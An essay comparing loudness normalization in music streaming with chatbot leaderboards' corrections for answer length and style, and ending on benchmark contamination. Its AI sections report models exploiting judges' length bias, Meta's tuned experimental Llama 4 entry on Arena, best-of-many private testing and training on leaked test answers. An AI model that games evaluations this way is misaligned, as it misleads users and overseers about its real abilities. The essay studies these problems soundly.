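In October 2013, just before an Audio Engineering Society convention in New York, the mastering engineer Bob Katz issued a press release titled *The Last Battle of the Loudness War Has Been Won* (2013). It predicted that the loudness war would be over by mid-2014. Katz had spent several hours measuring iTunes Radio, Apple's new streaming radio service. Songs averaged about −16.5 LUFS and were usually within 1.5 dB of that level, because Apple applied its Sound Check feature to everything and listeners couldn't switch it off.

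Apple was turning current pop hits down by more than 7 dB, and Katz expected producers to notice. He thought a heavily limited song would sound flat next to a more dynamic one played at the same loudness, so clients would stop asking for loud masters. He predicted that players would equalize loudness, that labels would stop making such loud masters, and that records would sound better. These predictions need separate evidence, because players can equalize loudness without labels changing how they make records.

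The press release also warned that iTunes Radio might limit the peaks of loud songs and make them sound "smaller". Katz withdrew this three weeks later in Malt's *Q&A* (2013), an interview for the trade publication CMU, saying that a bitrate problem had misled him. The correction weakened his forecast. If Apple had damaged loud songs, labels would have had a strong reason to avoid loud masters. Because Apple only turned the songs down, labels that kept mastering loudly lost an advantage without any new damage to their sound. Katz was also vaguer about timing in the interview, saying that dynamics would return "over time" and that engineers would keep making loud CDs for a while out of inertia.

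Others were less confident. Sound on Sound thought Katz might turn out to be right within a few years. Real HD-Audio's *The Loudness War is Over…Not!* objected that record companies would keep supplying heavily limited tracks. Two years later, in *Sound Board*, Katz (2015) himself asked whether engineers could stop the loudness war in streaming. Ian Shepherd, who had made predictions similar to Katz's about Spotify in 2009 and YouTube in 2015, admits in *Why the Loudness War Still Isn't Over* that he was "more than a little over-optimistic".

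### Equal playback

Katz was right about the players, although Apple didn't turn on Sound Check by default for ordinary listening until 2022. Ian Stewart, a mastering engineer who writes for the audio software company iZotope, estimates in *A LUFS and tonal analysis of the top-charting holiday songs in 2025* (2025) that about 85 percent of casual listeners now hear normalized music. His figure is as rough as Shepherd's earlier ones.

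A study of Turkish hits shows how well normalization works when it is turned on. *Streaming Servislerinin Normalizasyon Uygulamalarının Türkiye'deki Popüler Müzik Şarkılarına Etkileri* (Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu, 2023) measured the output of Spotify's own player for the service's ten most-streamed songs of 2022 in Turkey. Nine came out at −14 LUFS. The tenth came out at −14.8 LUFS, with its peaks at −1 dB, so Spotify had no room to turn it up further.

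The study compares these readings with the master files of Turkish hits from 2012 and 2016, which range from −13.4 to −6.4 LUFS, and concludes that song loudness has become standardized. But the researchers measured the 2022 songs with normalization switched on, which brings almost any loud master to −14 LUFS. Their result is good evidence about playback, but it doesn't show that labels made quieter masters.

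Songs with the same measured loudness can still sound louder or quieter than one another. Stewart compared popular Christmas songs on streaming services. Before normalization, Nat "King" Cole's "The Christmas Song", in what seems to be a plain transfer of the 1961 tape, measures −23.3 LUFS, and Kelly Clarkson's "Underneath the Tree" (2013) measures −8.8 LUFS. After normalization, Stewart thought the Cole recording sounded about as loud as anything on the list and the Clarkson song sounded "almost quiet".

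He suggests that services turn modern productions down too far because the meter gives too much weight to the highest treble, which those productions have more of. This fits poorly with the experiment by Pestana and colleagues, in which the meter tended to underestimate the loudness of bright instruments. He also suggests that some songs seemed loudest because they had passages that rose further above their own average. That agrees with Katz's prediction that conservatively mastered songs would sound "even a bit louder" on iTunes Radio. But the evidence comes from one engineer's listening, and from old acoustic arrangements that differ from modern pop in much more than limiting.

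### How loud hit records are now

To find out whether labels responded, researchers have to measure the files before a player adjusts their volume. Țînț and Drăgulin (2025), in *From Data to Hits*, bought the top 30 songs from each of four US *Billboard* year-end charts spaced ten years apart. Stewart (2024), in *Mastering trends in 2024*, measured 54 songs that reached the top ten of *Billboard*'s global chart in the first half of that year, excluding Christmas songs. The Turkish study adds ten songs for each year it covers.

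| Songs | Average loudness (LUFS) | Average peak-to-loudness ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| US hits, 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 |
| US hits, 2000 | about −9.5 | 10.6 |
| US hits, 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 |
| US hits, 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 |
| Global hits, early 2024 | −8.3 | – |
| Turkish hits, 2012 | −9.3 | 10.2 |
| Turkish hits, 2016 | −8.3 | 8.7 |
| Turkish hits, 2022 | masters not measured | 10.1 |

The loudness for 2000 is calculated from the average that Țînț and Drăgulin give for all 120 songs. The Turkish averages come from the song-by-song results, because the study's summary gives a ratio of 11 for 2012, which its measurements don't support. The study's list for 2016 also repeats two songs from 2012, so the 2016 row covers only the other eight.

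American hits were 0.8 loudness units quieter in 2020 than in 2010, and Țînț and Drăgulin attribute this to streaming normalization. Their other measurements make that doubtful. Adding the average peak-to-loudness ratio to the average loudness gives peaks of +1.3 dBTP in 2010 and +0.5 dBTP in 2020. Peaks fell about as much as loudness did, so the average gap between them was no wider, whereas it should have grown if engineers had used less limiting.

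The 1990 figures are also uncertain. The loudest of all 120 songs is Nelson's "(Can't Live Without Your) Love and Affection", a 1990 hit that measures −4.2 LUFS. Engineers had no look-ahead limiter until 1994, so the file on sale today is probably a later remaster. If the files for other 1990 hits are also remasters, the original releases were quieter than the table shows, and the gap in loudness between them and today's hits is even larger.

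Normalization changes a song's loudness and peaks by the same amount, so the Turkish songs of 2022 can still be compared with older ones by their peak-to-loudness ratio. The ratio was lower in 2016 than in 2012, but by 2022 it had returned almost exactly to its 2012 value. If the 2022 masters peaked at 0 dBTP, they averaged about −10 LUFS. With so few songs per year, though, a shift in popular genres could easily produce such differences.

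Newer figures are less thorough but support the same conclusion. Mastering The Mix's *Mastering Trends for 2026* reports that the loudest passages of the 15 most-streamed songs on Spotify in 2025 measured −6 to −7 LUFS. In Stewart's 2024 sample, the loudest three seconds of a song averaged −6 LUFS, and the whole song usually measured 2 to 4 units lower, so the 2025 songs probably fall mostly between −8 and −11. According to *Are dynamics dead?!* (2026), an episode of Shepherd's podcast The Mastering Show, the average mainstream release reaches −8 LUFS or louder, and club releases regularly reach −6 or even −4. The episode notes don't specify the sample behind these figures.

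*Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a much larger collection of 150,217 recordings that amateurs had uploaded to a free website for checking audio and labeled as masters. About 79 percent were louder than −14 LUFS, and nearly 92 percent were louder than −16. They still clustered around −14, the level that Spotify publishes, while chart hits are about 5 or 6 units louder.

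This may mean that amateurs follow published advice more closely than the professionals who make hits. But the users chose to have their work checked, so they may care more about such advice than other amateurs do. Most of the researchers also worked for the company that runs the website. The study has no comparable collection from before normalization, so it can't show whether recordings have become louder or quieter since then.

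Katz's measurements imply that pop masters were at about −9 LUFS in 2013, since Apple had to turn them down by 7 or 8 dB to reach −16.5. The hits of early 2024 were no quieter. Average loudness in these samples has stayed between about −8 and −9.5 since 2010, so the long rise of the CD era seems to have stopped for mainstream hits, but they show no sign of returning to the levels of 1990.

### The peak came before the players changed

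Loudness stopped rising too early for streaming to be the likely cause. Deruty and Tardieu wrote in 2014 that the loudness war may have peaked in 2004. Deruty and Pachet, using their larger collection, put the peak in the amount of limiting at 2006, in loudness at 2007 and in the loss of short-term dynamics at 2008. In 2007, almost everyone still heard records at the level the label had chosen. Spotify opened to the public only in October 2008, and YouTube began normalizing years later.

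Diminishing returns are a simpler explanation, since commercial records were already close to the point where further limiting adds little loudness. Complaints may also have contributed. The best-known complaints, about *Death Magnetic*, came a year after loudness peaked, but Bob Dylan and others had objected earlier. Neither explanation has been proved, and the exact peak year depends on which albums researchers choose and how they smooth the data.

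Deruty and Pachet also extrapolated the decline after 2007 by fitting a parabola to the years since the peak and calculating when each measure would return to its typical value before 1990. They predicted that loudness would return to that value in 2020, the amount of limiting in 2023 and short-term dynamics in 2026. The American hits of 2020 were still 3.7 units louder than those of 1990, with a peak-to-loudness ratio 3.3 dB smaller. The comparison isn't exact, because Deruty and Pachet used highly rated albums, not hit singles, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large error. The error came partly from the parabola, which falls faster and faster after its peak and so turned a slight decline over seven years into a predicted full recovery.

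Normalization could still have prevented a second rise. Limiting and clipping tools have kept improving, and Shepherd sees new ones advertised constantly. Without normalization, labels might have used them to push hits to the levels now common in club music. Club tracks have become louder than mainstream ones, which fits this idea, but taste in sound is also different in clubs. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar music made for normalized and unnormalized players, which none of these studies does.

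### Why engineers still make loud masters

Normalization removes the reward for mastering at −8 LUFS instead of −14, but it doesn't reward labels for returning to quieter masters. If most listeners hardly notice the damage from limiting, small advantages or habit can keep masters loud.

Loud masters still have an advantage on players without normalization. On services that normalize but never turn quiet tracks up, a master below the loudness target plays more quietly than the tracks around it, so an engineer who is unsure does better to err on the loud side.

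The people who approve a record also compare files before any service has adjusted them. In *Mastering loudness, dynamics, and EQ in today's music*, Brian Lee of Gateway Mastering says that the client's mix engineer usually dictates the loudness. By the time a song reaches the mastering engineer, the artist may have been listening to a loud version for weeks, and a more dynamic master would seem weak beside it. Katz had foreseen this and urged engineers to have their clients turn on Sound Check, so that they would hear their songs as the public would. That again left individual engineers to persuade their clients, which they had little success doing before 2013.

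Engineers pick up the habit of loud mastering from reference tracks, the finished songs they compare with their own work. Shepherd reports seeing people ask online every day how to make a master as loud as their favorite artist's. Research can also spread the habit. Țînț and Drăgulin, who wanted to give producers numerical targets for a "chart-ready" sound, recommend the 2020 hits as the reference. A producer who follows their advice will master at about −8.8 LUFS because other people did, whether or not that loudness helped those songs succeed.

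Some musicians also like the sound of loud recordings. Deruty suggested in Sound on Sound in 2011 that loudness may mark a musical style and not just be a bad commercial habit. Club music is the best evidence for this. Katz argued in 2013 that loud masters were pointless in clubs because the DJ controls the volume, but according to Shepherd, club releases are now the loudest of all. The Beatles' last song, "Now and Then", hardly needed extra loudness to get attention, yet iZotope measured it at −6.7 LUFS, louder than most current hits.

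Taste is hard to distinguish from habit, however. If each style had its own preferred density, Deruty and Pachet should have found a larger effect of genre. Musicians may have come to like dense recordings because the recordings around them were dense, much as Kirk's students came to prefer the restricted sound they heard most often.

Musicians and labels may also still believe that loudness helps them compete. The musicologist Egermann writes in *How did pop music get so loud?* that musicians and publishers generally want loud productions so that their songs attract attention, including on streaming platforms. Egermann offers no survey to support this, but a label that believes loud songs attract attention will act as though loudness were still rewarded.

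Mixes in Dolby Atmos, a surround format, have a firm loudness limit of −18 LUFS. Stewart notes that some songs therefore exist in a dynamic Atmos version and a denser stereo version. The same artists accept a more dynamic mix when the rules require it, so at least some of them are not strongly attached to a dense sound. But surround sound also spreads the instruments over many speakers, which reduces the need for compression, so the limit is not the only difference between the two versions.

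### Has the sound improved?

Katz's prediction about quality has the least support. None of these studies tested whether listeners think the records of 2024 sound better than those of 2007 at matched loudness. The available measurements give little reason to expect a large improvement in hits. The peak-to-loudness ratio of hits was 9.3 dB in both 2010 and 2020, although a service with a target of −14 LUFS leaves room for about 13 dB. Engineers could have made the peaks of drums and other short sounds nearly 4 dB higher without making the songs play any quieter.

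Peaks above full scale are still normal. In Țînț and Drăgulin's collection, 103 of the 120 songs exceed 0 dBTP, though conversion to Apple's compressed format may have caused some of these peaks. In 2024, Stewart found that only 11 of 54 hits had true peaks below 0 dBTP. Spotify recommends that masters louder than −14 LUFS stay below −2 dBTP, and none of the 54 did. Turning such a song down by 6 dB makes it much less likely to overload the listener's equipment, but doesn't restore any flattened peaks.

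The contrast between quiet and loud passages did increase for a time. In Deruty and Pachet's collection, loudness range rose after 2006 and by 2014 was higher than in any earlier year since 1967. They suspect that musicians were trying to counter the loudness war but chose the wrong kind of dynamics, since limiting had mostly damaged the short peaks. Among American hits, loudness range barely changed, from 5.8 units in 2010 to 6.0 in 2020.

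If normalization has freed artists to choose their own level, loudness might vary more between songs even if the average doesn't fall. Stewart sees a hint of this in the range of his 2024 sample, from Taylor Swift's "Who's Afraid of Little Old Me?" at −11.1 LUFS to Tate McRae's "greedy" at −6. But most of the songs are within one unit of the average. The spread within a typical year of Deruty and Pachet's collection was about twice as wide, though that collection consists of highly rated albums, which are naturally more varied than the top-ten hits in Stewart's sample.

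Some popular artists do use the freedom to release more dynamic recordings. A recent shortlist for the Dynamic Range Day Award, published in Sound on Sound, includes Bruno Mars's *The Romantic* and U2's *Days of Ash*. Shepherd's event gives the award to show that dynamic records can succeed, so its organizers deliberately look for such exceptions.

Listeners have gained more from the change in playback than from any change in new records. On a player without normalization, the 1961 recording of "The Christmas Song" would sound much quieter than "Underneath the Tree". A streaming service plays the two at a similar loudness, and the older recording keeps all its original peaks.

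## Chatbot leaderboards that correct for answer length and style

Streaming services removed loudness as a factor in comparing songs without asking labels to change their masters. The operators of two AI leaderboards have tried to do the same with the length and formatting of chatbot answers. People comparing two answers tend to favor the one that is longer or has more headings, bold text and lists, and so do the AI models often used in place of human judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate answers with deliberate flaws, and found that style biased the ratings. A developer can therefore raise a model's rank by training it to write longer, more heavily formatted answers, even if they are no more accurate.

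### From votes to ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. The project later became a company called LMArena, now named Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

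Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each model has a rating, and the odds depend only on D, the rating of model A minus the rating of model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the formula puts A about 100 points ahead. If B also wins 64 of 100 against C, A is about 200 points ahead of C and should win 76 of 100 votes against it, even if voters have never compared the two. Real votes aren't this consistent, so a program searches for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable.

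On November 22, 2026, Arena's ranking for everyday chat covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up. Under Arena's rating formula, it would win about 51 of 100 votes against the runner-up and about 55 of 100 against the model in 15th place, which was 34 points behind. Because the leading models are so close, a small advantage from style can change their order.

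### Subtracting the effect of length

In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. For every vote, they first compare the lengths of the two answers, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They divide the difference by the sum:

s = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

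Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives an *s* of 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. The same calculation applies to the number of headings, bold passages and lists.

The next step adds these style differences to the rating formula. With length alone, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + k × s)/400))

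The number *k* is the advantage of length in rating points, and it is the same for every model. The program estimates *k* and all the ratings together from the votes. Arena then publishes the ratings without the length term, as estimates of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose *k* is 100 (an invented figure) and A's answers are three times as long as B's, so *s* is 0.5. A's extra length is then worth 50 points. If the two models are otherwise equally good, A wins about 57 of 100 votes. The plain formula rates A 50 points above B, while style control rates them equally. If A won only 50 of 100 votes despite its longer answers, style control would rate it 50 points below B.

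The program can separate length from ability because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If model A beats model B mostly on prompts where A writes more, and other pairs of models show the same pattern, the program attributes A's wins to length. If A wins just as often with shorter answers, the program attributes the wins to A's ability.

Length mattered much more than formatting. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. These shifts show that style affects the ratings, but they don't show that the corrected order is right.

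Judging by Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the corrected ranking had become the default for text by August 2025, though Arena also publishes the uncorrected version. In May 2026 Arena began using the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes cast partway through a conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), also controls for style.

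### One model, told to be brief or thorough

AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard popular in 2023 and 2024, provides the clearest measurement of how much a developer can gain from longer answers. It gives a model 805 instructions, and an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score, called a win rate, is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias toward longer answers. But once developers were competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that they could exploit an AI judge's bias in ways that would probably not work on people.

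Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the win rate with a formula similar to Arena's:

P(win) = logistic(q + a × tanh(Δ/σ) + h)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term *q* is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and *h* adjusts for how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length and σ is its standard deviation, the typical size of such differences. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The researchers estimate these terms from the judge's past decisions, set Δ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. They estimate the length effect *a* separately for each model, which Arena does not do.

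They tested the correction by telling the same models either to "answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Each cell gives the win rate in percent before and after correction.

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
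| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

A single sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after correction. The effect almost vanished for Mixtral, but much of it remained for other models. The gap between the concise and detailed versions of Claude 2.1 shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly, although both gaps became smaller relative to the models' scores, which rose after correction. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be concise could leave out something useful.

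The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The company Snorkel's version of the open model Mistral, tuned to please judges, wrote longer answers than the baseline and fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the length bias, though training on judgments that favored long answers could also have produced them without the developer intending it.

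After the length correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Arena's votes also favored long answers, and Arena did not yet correct for style. The closer match suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length even more than people did, though the corrected score may still have favored long answers. AI judges may also wrongly reward things other than length. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

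A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was an appropriately low 3.7 percent. But because the model lost whenever its answers were short and won whenever they were of normal length, the formula treated the losses as an effect of length and predicted a win rate of 25.9 percent. The researchers then added a penalty on large values of *a*, which lowered the score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Advertisers can similarly exploit the averaging in the loudness meter by putting one short burst in a quiet commercial.

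### Llama 4 and the private tests

In the spring of 2025, seven months after style control became available, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena that differed from the version it released to the public. In a statement that Willison reproduced that April, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the released version to the site. Willison later quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

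According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled training data, the tuned model answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis and never gave a plain answer. Surge also checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, and a disagreement rate alone doesn't prove who was right.

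Later rankings give an idea of the gap between the two versions of Maverick. A plain Bradley-Terry calculation in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, puts the experimental version ninth on data published in July 2025, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the released Maverick is 260th. The comparison is rough because the later ranking probably includes style control, which would have lowered the experimental version too.

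Meta had also tried many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million contests and found 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Developers could see their anonymous models' scores without having to publish them, so they could try many versions and release only the best.

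Part of the gain from testing several models and picking the highest-rated one is luck. Arena estimates a new model's rating from a few thousand votes, often with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. If a developer tests 27 equally good models, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

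Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. Arena had a better objection to the paper's simulations. One passage of the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions, and another puts it at about 50 points from twenty. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated models differ, and Arena said the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

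New votes correct for luck, but if the 27 versions really differ, the developer can still release the one that Arena's voters like most, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good test should help developers find their best model. That depends on how closely the voters' taste matches what other users need, and the Llama 4 episode suggests that the two can differ a good deal.

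Private tests also give developers data, because companies that run their own models can collect the prompts visitors send them. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) received a combined 29.7 percent. Some companies' models also appeared in far more contests than others'. On its busiest day in early 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of contests, compared with 3.3 percent for one from the small company Reka.

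Arena disputed the paper's figure for open models, saying they made up 40.9 percent of the total, not 8.8 percent. Most of the gap arises because the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's open-weight models brings it to 38.6 percent.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained copies of one model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. This shows that a developer can train for the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write without making the model much better at anything else. The experiment can't show how far a model would climb in the live ranking because, as Arena pointed out, ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge.

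Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its operators about how rarely its models appeared. The recommendations would have helped Cohere, but the researchers backed their main claims with data, and Arena confirmed that it allowed private testing. Arena denied that the practice was secret or favored large companies, saying its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

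Style control can't correct for either practice because it adjusts only for features of the answers that voters compare, not for a developer's unpublished scores or extra training data.

### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena adopted some of them in its policy of April 30, 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
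|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased versions, and it may withdraw them |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; developers may test several versions if the site has capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule; Arena may retire a model that has a newer version or cheaper and better rivals |
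| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with extra contests for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has done more to address lucky scores and mismatches between tested and released versions. Since September 2025, it has put a "preliminary" label on the score of any model it first tested anonymously, until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a score before the model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule would have caught the experimental Maverick, but a developer may still test 27 versions and release the one that voters like best. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from their private tests.

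The company that runs Arena is less neutral than those who controlled the loudness meter. It collects the votes that its ranking depends on through its own website, and it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other customers, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes the ranking code and a fraction of the data, but they can't rerun the vote.

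Arena has also started to measure things that a preference vote can miss. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, which began in July 2026, and an index of unauthorized actions and deception by AI agents, which began in October. These new measures can have flaws too. One score for agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September.

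### Long answers still reach the user

Nobody seems to have published evidence that leading models write shorter or plainer answers because of these corrections. The little that is known about style suggests the opposite. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) noted that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and it extended style control to cover emojis and emotional tone. Style control had previously covered only length and formatting, so developers may have moved to a kind of appeal that it did not measure. But they may also have wanted friendlier products for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard. And as Arena notes, a positive tone may simply accompany better answers.

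One reason to expect little change is that style control affects only the ranking. Loudness normalization changes what listeners hear, but when Arena lowers a wordy model's rating, its users still get the wordy answers, and they may like them for the same reasons the voters did. In the label game, the correction reduces the transfer a developer gains through the leaderboard but not the part it gains directly from users. A developer that cares more about keeping users than about its rank has no reason to change how its model writes.

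Streaming services can turn a song down without removing any of the music. A chatbot service could not do the same by cutting every answer to the same length, because that would remove some of the content.

Li and colleagues note that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Their formula removes the average advantage of longer answers, whether it comes from padding or from useful explanation. If the better models also tend to explain more, the corrected ranking underrates them. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the two effects by varying the length of answers independently of their quality.

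The right correction may also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so it returned its search leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry ratings while it studied the difference.

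## Benchmarks whose answers leak into training data

Arena can correct for long answers because a program can count the words, but it has no way to correct for leaked answers. A model trained on a question and its solution may repeat the solution, and the result can look exactly like an answer the model worked out. AI researchers call this problem contamination.

### How answers get into training data

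Developers can easily train a language model on a benchmark without meaning to, because they train on enormous collections of text and code, much of it from the public web. Benchmark makers often post their questions there for others to use, and people discuss the solutions. Many benchmarks also take their questions from older material, such as exams or bug reports, so the answers were public before the benchmark existed.

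Some benchmark makers add a canary string to their files, a unique code that developers can search for when they clean their training data. This works only if developers search for it and people who copy the questions also copy the code.

Developers can also train on test questions deliberately, or write practice problems that closely resemble them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training to the benchmark with coaching a high-school student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Outsiders can seldom tell whether test questions got into the training data by accident or on purpose, because the leading developers keep that data secret.

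Keeping the questions private doesn't fully solve the problem, because a tester often has to send them to the developer's servers, as Arena's visitors do with their prompts.

### Fresh questions and suspicious answers

The most direct way to check for leaked answers is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They hired people to write about 1,200 new problems, called the set GSM1k, and kept it private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more points, but the correlation was loose, so memorized questions explained only part of the drop.

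The gaps are larger for a newer pair of benchmarks. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of office and professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, wrote additional tasks and kept them private. Mercor's leaderboard shows scores on both GDPval and the private tasks, in percent.

| Model | Public GDPval | Private version | Drop |
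|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

The private tasks may be harder, which would lower every score. Harder tasks alone don't easily explain why the drops differ so much, or why Fable 5 comes last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The other developers may have tuned their models more closely to GDPval, with or without access to its answers. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are misleading.

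Researchers can sometimes use dates to check for leaks instead of writing a second, similar benchmark. A model's training data ends at a known or estimated cut-off date, and questions that first appeared later can't be in it. LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark of programming-contest problems, includes the date each problem came out. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from the website LeetCode that came out after the model did, which suggests that it had trained on some of the older ones.

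The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison with a video game. Models have a lot of information about *Slay the Spire*, which came out nearly a decade ago, so Epoch also had them play the sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players also win more often there (about 95 percent, against 85). The test therefore can't show how much prior knowledge helped with the original, but Astra's results on the sequel make it unlikely that it relied on memory alone.

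Errors in a benchmark can also help show whether a model has seen the answers. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, contain mistakes. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) concludes that no model could score much above 93 percent without cheating. A model that scored 99 percent would have to give the answer key's wrong answers, which it could hardly do without having seen the key.

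### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original description of the bug and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it, and must write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

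The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unclear problem descriptions and unfair tests. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. It released them in August 2024, and developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a leading model.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

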